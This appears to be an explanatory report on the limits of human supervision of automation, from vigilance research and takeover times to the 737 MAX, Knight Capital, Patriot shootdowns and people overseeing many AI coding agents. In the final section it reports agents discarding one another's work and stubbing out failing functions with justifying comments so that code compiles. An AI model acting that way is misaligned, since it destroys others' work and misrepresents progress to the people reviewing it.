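Some researchers combine the explanations by proposing that people keep watch best at a moderate level of demand. In one study, performance declined markedly when mental load was low or high but not when it was moderate, although this result does not always replicate. Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single theory will explain all the findings, because the tasks differ too much. Someone looking for a faint signal in a fast stream of similar ones may well run short of attention. The survey operator has an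 easy display to read and almost nothing to do, so boredom, mind wandering and the appeal of other activities are more likely to explain why he misses something.

### Detecting a fault and deciding to report it

People may report fewer faults because they have become worse at telling faults from normal events, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate alone can't be used to tell these causes apart.

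Signal detection theory can, if the experimenter also counts false alarms. Suppose the survey operator's depth reading wobbles from time to time, mostly because of currents but in a few cases because of a fault. Each wobble gives him some evidence of a fault. Wobbles caused by faults give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a strong current can look more like a fault than a minor fault does.

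The supervisor's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from faults and the average evidence from normal events, measured in standard deviations. His criterion is the amount of evidence he requires before reporting a fault. If he becomes stricter, he reports fewer real faults but also raises fewer false alarms. If his sensitivity falls, he misses more faults or raises more false alarms, wherever he sets the criterion.

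The best criterion depends on how common faults are. If the evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread, and a missed fault costs as much as a false alarm, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

$$c^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of events that are faults and $c^*$ is measured from the average evidence for a normal event. The share of faults that the operator catches is then

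$$\Phi(d' - c^*)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Suppose that $d'$ is 3, which is good discrimination. When half of the events are faults, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is 1.5, halfway between the two averages. The operator then catches about 93% of the faults. When only 1% of events are faults, the best criterion rises to 3.03, slightly more evidence than an average fault provides. The operator now catches just under half of the faults, although his ability to tell them from normal events hasn't changed.

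| Share of events that are faults | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Best criterion | Faults caught | Normal events reported as faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 3 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 3.09 | 28% | 0.10% |

If his sensitivity then falls to 2.5, he catches only about 28%. Nearly all of this further loss comes from the reduced sensitivity, because his criterion hardly changes. Even if the criterion stayed at 3.03, he would catch only about 30%.

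Missing half of the faults can be the best an operator can do if misses and false alarms are equally bad. If ten of a thousand events are faults, an operator using the strict criterion catches about five of them and raises about one false alarm, making about six errors in total. With the criterion of 1.5, he catches about nine faults but raises 66 false alarms, making about 67 errors.

If the survey operator raises a false alarm, the vehicle surfaces for nothing and wastes some survey time, but missing a flooded compartment could mean losing the vehicle. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly cancels the rarity of faults in the example, and the best criterion is 1.5 again. An operator who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore be too reluctant to report faults with serious consequences.

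People may catch fewer signals as a watch goes on because they start out expecting signals to be more common than they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which participants tended at first to report more signals than there were. As they learned how rare signals were, they reported fewer, and so caught fewer real ones. Training could produce the same pattern. A new operator who has practised on a simulator where something fails every few minutes will expect faults, and then spend weeks learning that they are rare.

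### Which component declines

Researchers have argued since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals over time. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's participants did not show this decline, which makes theirs an odd study of it. But by the late 1970s, after many more experiments, most of the evidence supported a stricter criterion. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

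Raja Parasuraman thought the results depended on the task. In one of his experiments, participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, which they could do from the sound alone. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with their memory of the usual tone. Participants became less willing to report a signal in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when they had to compare with memory at the faster rate.

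A 1995 review of 42 studies by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in most of the 138 conditions it compared, including many with slow events. The average loss was 0.71, measured as the change from the beginning to the end of the watch relative to the variation in the data. These findings weakened the conclusion that slow automation mainly makes people stricter because it produces few events.

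Some of these losses of sensitivity may not be real. In many vigilance tasks, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. In the worked example, faults are rare and the criterion is strict, so only about one normal event in 800 leads to a false alarm. When people become stricter still, they catch fewer signals, but the experimenter can't measure any further drop in false alarms. The calculated sensitivity then falls even though only the criterion has changed.

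Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. In one group, all the other words named ordinary objects, which were easy to reject. In the other, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, and these led to enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analysed all the words together, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, people had become stricter about when to respond but no less sensitive. They concluded that there was little basis for attributing the decrement mainly to lost sensitivity. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree on this point.

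In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and plotted how detection rose with strength, early and late in the task. Their method also allowed for lapses, moments when a person fails to respond however clear the signal is. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top. They found evidence of all three changes.

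Later work supports only two of them, lapses and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate report that when other researchers applied the same method to a large dataset from Luna and colleagues, what had looked like a loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise say that later studies using this approach found only lapses and a stricter criterion to be robust. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every kind of watch, and older findings with fast, difficult tasks support this view. For slow automation, though, the evidence for lapses and a stricter criterion is now stronger.

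A supervisor who misses a fault may not have been looking, or may have seen something odd and decided that it was nothing. Better eyesight or a sharper display would not necessarily help in either case. Automation can also remove the evidence of a fault. While the underwater vehicle's fins hide the flooding, $d'$ is close to zero for someone who watches only the depth reading, and watching it more closely will not raise $d'$.

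### Boredom, fatigue and complacency

The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over time, while boredom is a state of mind that comes with monotonous work or too little to do. People often use the two terms for the same problem, but a bored operator may still catch every fault, and someone doing a fast, difficult inspection may miss more and more faults without being bored.

Fatigue can come from lack of sleep or from the work itself. Some researchers distinguish active fatigue, which comes from too much mental work, from passive fatigue, which comes from too little. An operator who has slept badly can perform poorly from the first minute, so there may be little further decline to measure.

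Complacency is harder to define, and some critics dismiss it as a common-sense label with little science behind it. Wang and Pinto describe a working definition in which a person monitors automation less often than they should and performance visibly suffers as a result. Mackworth's participants could not be complacent in this sense because they had no automation to rely on. An alert, well-rested operator can be complacent if a system has worked for so long that they have stopped checking it.

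Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993 with a cockpit simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

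That last result shows that participants could recognise the faults, but with other work to do, they gave the automation less attention when it behaved consistently. It makes sense to check a reliable system less often, since someone who constantly checked a nearly perfect one would neglect everything else. It would therefore be unfair to call every missed fault complacency. Even so, Wang and Pinto report that people miss more failures as reliability increases.

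In an experiment published in 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues studied boredom over a period closer to a real shift. Thirty people each spent four hours supervising several simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed little help. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. They could read, eat or use the internet, as people do on quiet shifts when they are allowed to.

The participant with the best score also paid the most attention to the simulation, but the next-best performers did almost as well while distracted for nearly a third of the time. They may have been good at returning to the task when needed, and the vehicles could often wait. Operators can't safely be distracted for as long when they have less time to respond. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator of an Uber test car was looking at her phone shortly before the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

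### Slow work at sea, in orbit and at telescopes

Plans for uncrewed cargo ships would give some operators a job much like the survey operator's. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a "six-ships concept", in which one person on shore supervises up to six vessels in open water with little traffic. The operator would inspect each vessel once an hour, for about ten minutes.

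Six ten-minute inspections fill the hour, so this operator would always be busy but see very little happen. Each ship would also go unwatched for fifty minutes at a time. If a problem began just after an inspection, triggered no alarm and left a response window of half an hour, the operator would lose actual control over it before the next inspection, however well he concentrated.

The supervising operator's main command switches a ship from automatic to remote control. He can fail to give it when the ship needs help, give it unnecessarily, or give it at the wrong time. Zhang and colleagues report that prolonged monitoring can increase boredom. They also warn that operators on shore lose their "ship sense", which includes feeling the vessel move and seeing outside. A crew member who feels an unusual roll may look for the cause before any instrument shows a problem. An operator on shore has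 to find the problem on a screen, and Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship with current displays. These are concerns about a proposed way of working, not results from a trial with six ships.

Satellite operators already supervise largely automated systems. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) explain in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* that a satellite can usually switch to a backup unit automatically when a component fails. A person might respond too late to prevent a service interruption, and nobody can go up to repair the component. Operators check that the switch worked and then look for the cause. They therefore have control over what happens after the first response, but little or none over the response itself.

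On many shifts nothing fails, so operators contact the satellite, check its condition, update its position data, and wait. Military teams do this day and night, often in secure, windowless rooms, so shift work can add fatigue to the boredom. People also stop noticing warnings that never change. Heinrich and colleagues describe errors attributed to complacency, from inaccurate records to procedural mistakes that disable a satellite. They rely mostly on research from aviation and other industries because few studies examine satellite operators, and they call for more studies that do.

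Working on a quiet system may also make people feel less responsible. Felix Lockman, an astronomer at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in the United States, raised this worry about telescopes in *Can Remote Observing Be Good Observing?* (1993). At his observatory, operators looked after the telescopes while astronomers looked after the data. He thought that automation reduces a person's sense of responsibility because the computer appears to be in charge, and that motivational sessions would not easily fix this.

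The observatory was then building a large radio telescope at Green Bank in West Virginia and had considered putting its operator in a laboratory several miles away. Lockman thought this would be a serious mistake because an operator who saw the telescope only through a terminal would come to see the terminal as the job and stop feeling responsible for the telescope. He mentions a colleague at another observatory who had to send staff back to the telescope regularly because they lost touch with what was happening there.

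His essay is an opinion based on experience, and he offers no measurements. It is consistent with the flight simulator study, in which participants felt less involved as the system made more of the decisions. But a sense of responsibility is different from a sense of agency. An operator can accept that a telescope is in her care while feeling that she has no influence on what it does, and she may also have full control of it without feeling responsible.

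Lockman's own example of strong responsibility comes from Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin, where no switch would stop astronomers from raising the movable floor into the back of a telescope with a 40-inch lens. His host believed that knowing this had made generations of astronomers more reliable than any mechanical device. Lockman was impressed, but said he would have installed the switch anyway.

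## What happens when a system acts faster than a person can follow?

When a system acts too fast, even an alert and skilled supervisor can run out of time to intervene, either because a single action is over too soon or because actions arrive faster than anyone can check them. The supervisor of a slow system usually has enough time but may not notice the need to intervene.

### The stages of an intervention

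To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it within the response window. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message, and a broken-down van blocks the lane ahead. A chime makes her look up. She has to see the van, realise that the car will not avoid it, choose between braking and changing lanes, and get her hands and feet to the controls. If the window is four seconds, and she needs one second to look up and one to reach the controls, she has two seconds to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.

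The stages can overlap, because the driver can reach for the wheel while she is still working out what is happening. Reaching is also the most predictable stage. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another. Most of the variation in response time probably comes from understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

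People can speed up those two stages, but a supervisor who does so may act within the window and still do the wrong thing. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that people under time pressure act on less evidence, attend mainly to whatever stands out, and become more committed to their first choice. Experts can still do well with rules of thumb learned from experience.

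### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured interventions most thoroughly in automated driving. Takeover time runs from the car's request for help, or the first sign of danger if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

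Those figures are a range of averages, so they understate how much individual drivers differ. In the experiment with the slowest average, which gave drivers a 60-second countdown, the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds. Across the studies, groups with longer averages tended to vary more.

Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over when holding a device such as a phone, and about one second less on their second takeover. They also took about 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have been able to do it faster, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

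Nearly all of these studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a message would respond.

Average response time is also a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to start responding, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about one driver in twenty would take more than six seconds and about one in sixty more than seven.

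The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision. Researchers often set it at seven seconds. The driver has less time than that to respond, because the car still needs time to slow down or change lanes afterward. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these left six seconds after a takeover that took 2.65 seconds. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

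Some real cars have given far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. On average, one car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest average in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow. To stay in the lane, drivers had to watch the road and act before the request came.

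Drivers can take over quickly but badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane, and moderately more crashes. This is a correlation, and drivers may take over quickly because the situation is already dangerous. Both meta-analyses found that drivers take longer when they have more time, but their findings on urgency differ. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis found slower ones after urgent requests.

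### One fast action or too many actions

A single action can happen too quickly for a person to respond. If a driver has half a second to stay in the lane, a second driver in the passenger seat would not help, because neither could respond in time. A supervisor can also fall behind when each action allows plenty of time but there are too many of them, and then a second person does help.

Suppose a reviewer checks the actions that a system proposes and needs two minutes, on average, to decide on each one. Her capacity is 30 decisions an hour. If items arrive at random, and most need less than two minutes but a few need much more, the average time from an item's arrival to her decision is

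$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is her capacity and $\lambda$ is the number of items that arrive each hour. (The formula assumes that she takes items in order and that the review times follow an exponential distribution.) At 24 items an hour, an item takes ten minutes to clear, of which it spends eight waiting. At 29 an hour, it takes an hour. She is still faster than the stream on average, but she has almost no spare time in which to recover when several items arrive together or one takes unusually long.

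If each decision is useful only within ten minutes (a sixth of an hour), the share that comes too late is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)/6}$.

| Items per hour | Share of the time she is busy | Average time to clear an item | Decisions later than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 3.3 minutes | 5% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 40 | 100% | keeps growing | nearly all, before long |

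She can take only about twelve items an hour if she is to decide on 95% of them in time. She would then have nothing to review for more than half of her shift, and might find it hard to stay attentive. If her employer cuts that idle time to save money, she can no longer respond as quickly.

At 40 items an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 items are waiting, which is two hours and forty minutes of work. She can keep pace alone only by spending 90 seconds on each item instead of two minutes.

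### When a veto becomes a formality

She will probably save most of those 30 seconds by spending less time checking whether the action is right, because she can't open an item or press a button much faster. If she needs the full two minutes to find the flaw in a bad proposal, she will approve it.

If actions wait for her approval, the backlog slows the whole operation and people press her to approve faster. If actions go ahead unless she objects within ten minutes, most of them soon go ahead before she has looked at them. The same thing can happen when AI agents produce work faster than people can review it.

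She has the same authority to refuse an action at 40 items an hour as at 12. At 12, she can usually find a bad action and stop it in time. At 40, her veto is only formal, because she can still press the button to refuse an action but doesn't have time to find a reason to. Neerincx and colleagues likewise argue that meaningful human control depends on when people make decisions and how long they have to think, as well as on who decides. They base this on a literature review and two expert workshops, and did not test it in an experiment.

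Approval records alone aren't enough to tell which kind of veto she has. Someone who approves everything may be supervising an excellent system or may have stopped reading. Her feeling of control isn't a reliable guide either, because what she approves still happens after she presses the button. Participants in the flight simulator had a stronger sense of agency when they pressed only the final button than when they just watched, so approving items at speed may preserve some of a supervisor's feeling of control after she has lost most of her actual control.

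### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing assessed the safety of its 737 MAX airliner, it assumed that pilots could easily overrule an automatic system called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on their control columns. If the sensor still indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

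The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, and immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, Boeing expected a response within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

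Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that could cause it. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had to deal with both in October 2018. The captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The flight manual did not describe MCAS. The pilots raised the nose more than twenty times, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

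The pilots of flight 610 could have stopped MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Another crew had done so in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. The pilots of flight 610 had several minutes and responded quickly each time the stabiliser moved, but they apparently lacked an explanation that would have led them to the switches. They had to look for one while flying the aircraft and dealing with several alarms.

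In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more than the crew in the first crash, because Boeing had since sent out a bulletin. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and the first officer reported that he could not trim it by hand. Electric trim later came back into use, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The switches still worked at 35 seconds, but they could no longer save the aircraft unless the pilots had another way to raise the nose.

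Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe both accidents as a tug-of-war and point out that the system was designed with no way to detect or resolve one. The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts that accompany a fault affect the pilots' response. The crew who landed safely had shown that overruling MCAS was possible, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would do it reliably.

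### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, made more than four million unintended trades in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. On the eighth, orders meant for the new code triggered an old function that kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the customer's order.

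Staff had an early chance to find the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, the software turned 212 customer orders into trades at an average of about 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to review each one. Staff could see large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the tool that displayed them relied on people to watch it and gave no automatic warning. Staff tried to find the cause while trading continued, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That set off the old function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

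Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trades whatever their cause. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have done the same, but Knight had no such limit and no written procedures for an incident like this. Its staff spent much of the available time trying to understand the fault, when they could have stopped the trades first. The pilots of the 737 MAX could not stop the aircraft while they worked out what was wrong.

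### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot, an American air defence system, detects and classifies incoming objects and can shoot them down with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

According to the inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, apparently coming towards them. They sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had little information about who was flying where. They fired in what they believed was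 self-defence.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

One minute is long compared with a driver's takeover time, and it was enough for the crew to notice the symbol, make a check and fire. It was much less useful for working out whether the symbol was wrong, because nearly all their evidence came from the system they were supposed to check. With so little independent information, their authority to hold fire was close to a formality.

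In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, described the system's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very small rate of misclassification was likely to produce some false targets. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

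### Speed in cyber defence

Attacks on computer networks can unfold faster than any of these events, and speed is only one reason defenders lose control of them. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes three properties of cyberspace that limit what people can do there. Variety is the enormous range of states and behaviours that connected systems can produce. Malleability is how easily people can change those systems. Altering a few bits can disable a machine or redirect internet traffic. Velocity is how fast information moves and computers process it.

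Salmond and colleagues argue that variety and velocity make cyberspace largely inscrutable because people can't take in its state. Cyberspace is also malleable, so its state may have changed by the time they work it out. Someone who can't tell how a network works, or whether their last action had any effect, doesn't know what to change next and so loses agency. By agency, Salmond and colleagues mean the ability to influence one's environment, which is close to actual control. They don't address whether operators feel in control in this argument.

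The paper is conceptual and has no measurements that separate the effects of the three properties. It does give a good reason not to blame speed alone. Attackers can need months or years to study a target network and build tools for it. If people with that much time struggle to understand a network, slowing down its defensive software would not by itself let a supervisor understand the network.

Salmond and colleagues draw on the cybernetic principle that a controller needs at least as much variety as what it controls. To meet this requirement, people can simplify the environment or increase their own capacity to handle it, for example by giving software agents authority over small parts of the network. Salmond and colleagues acknowledge that these agents are also part of cyberspace and add to its variety. A defender who deploys software to regain control of a network therefore also has to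 supervise that software.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity network that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, while the official procedures take minutes or longer. Nobody can approve the isolation as it happens. People exercise their authority earlier, when they design the system and decide what it may do. The analyst who wrote a rule for isolating computers did this a month before the forty isolations.

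Their substation scenario is invented, and they describe fully independent defence systems as still largely conceptual or at an early stage. Operators of critical infrastructure typically limit automatic responses to actions on the computer network, and do not let software change safety-critical equipment without human authorisation.

Speed can also be the reason for using an automated system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute make this case in a joint report, arguing that defenders need to act before attackers achieve their goals. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, attackers released software that deleted files computers needed to start up. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published ways to identify it. But the attackers were already inside the networks by then, and the software was still disabling computers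 in Ukraine at least a month later.

If the analyst had insisted on approving each isolation, she would have kept control over every action her software took, but an intruder might have taken control of the network while she was reading. Letting the software act without her approval may have given her more control over the network, provided the software was right often enough. If most of the forty computers were clean, isolating them interrupted people's work and added little protection.

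CSET also accepts that some situations do not need autonomous defence, such as those where speed is not the limiting factor. In the analyst's case, the need for speed could justify letting the software isolate the forty computers before she had read the alerts, but not erase them, because erasing an isolated computer can wait until she has checked it.

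## What changes when one person supervises many AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person who supervises one agent may have nothing to do for minutes at a time. If she starts more agents while she waits, they can produce more than she can read, and she then has to cope with slow and fast automation at once. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, a post for the AI company Anthropic, that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

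Suppose each agent works for $w$ minutes and then delivers something that takes her $h$ minutes to check. If the agents deliver at even intervals, the number that exactly fills her time is

$$n = 1 + \frac{w}{h}$$

If each agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of checking, one supervisor can keep six agents busy. With only one agent, she is idle for ten minutes in every twelve. With twelve, she can either keep spending two minutes on each check, which leaves each agent waiting for her half the time, or cut each check to about 55 seconds so that none of them has to wait. Real agents finish at irregular times, so some would be waiting even with fewer than six. While she checks one agent's work, she also isn't watching the others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating attention, in which the supervisor has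 to choose which agents to scrutinise and the agents need rules for when to stop and ask her.

### How long an agent runs

The "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, though people sometimes take it as the time an agent can work unattended. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The model might finish a five-hour task much sooner than a person would, so the figure doesn't indicate how long a supervisor will have to wait.

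Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted in Claude Code, its programming agent, from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Very long turns were rare but getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described newer models as suitable to leave running for hours on large tasks.

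### Waiting for one agent

Even a wait of a minute or two can be awkward. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call such intervals "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company (four software engineers, four designers and four researchers), whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. In calls of about half an hour, they asked each person to describe their two or three most recent waits rather than what they usually did.

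Participants couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said it could be five seconds or an hour. Eleven of the twelve had switched to other work while they waited, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they intended, and they lost focus on the main task. They also couldn't stop thinking about the agent, because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Pu and colleagues point out that someone who leaves an agent running has to keep track of two things at once, whereas the main cost of an ordinary interruption is picking up the first task again.

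Ten participants said they often stayed to watch the agent and catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. Watching can therefore preserve some actual control. But participants mostly felt that they were wasting their time, partly because the trace, the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions, was too dense for them to pick out the decisions and errors that mattered. One participant regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, couldn't evaluate the work and just trusted it. Participants who did spot a doubtful decision still had to think of an alternative, usually in a separate window that had none of the context.

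The survey operator watching a depth reading has almost nothing to look at. An agent's trace changes constantly, but very few of the changes need a response, and recognising those takes time and expertise.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own window. It lists choices the agent made without instructions and answers questions about the run. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications with and without Sidecar, and the researchers recorded 119 waits. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Their median rating of how involved they felt in what the AI was doing rose from 3.5 to 5 out of 7 with Sidecar, but their rating of mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

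Six participants said that Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. This is some evidence of better actual control, but Pu and colleagues did not plant errors and count how many of them participants missed. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code itself, and five said its novelty was one reason for their interest.

### More work than anyone can read

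The strain affects organisations as well as individuals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends.

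Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

Human reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the additional ones were larger, so each reviewer probably had more than twice as much code to read. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment, as the reviewer in the queue example might once her backlog starts to grow.

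Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed changes and fixed them afterwards about as often as before. The automated reviewers may have made up for less human attention, or some faults may not have been found yet. The company let its developers use AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry. They also could not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

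Records from open-source projects give weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't account for the whole difference. The overall gap in review rates between AI and non-AI pull requests is smaller, typically about 8 percentage points, and disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests produced by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

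*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much more extreme case. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. At their peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Someone reading one line a second would read 60 a minute, and would need 35 eight-hour days to read the million or so lines in the final change.

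Sumner read only samples of the output. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. When Sumner found a problem, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

He had to do this about two minutes into the full translation, when agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. He had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed such a justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

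Sumner had a lot of control over whether the new version went into use. None of the code entered Bun until he merged it, so he could take as long as he needed to decide. He had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on the translation. He waited until every test passed and confirmed that the tests were running. He had less control over behaviour that the tests did not cover.

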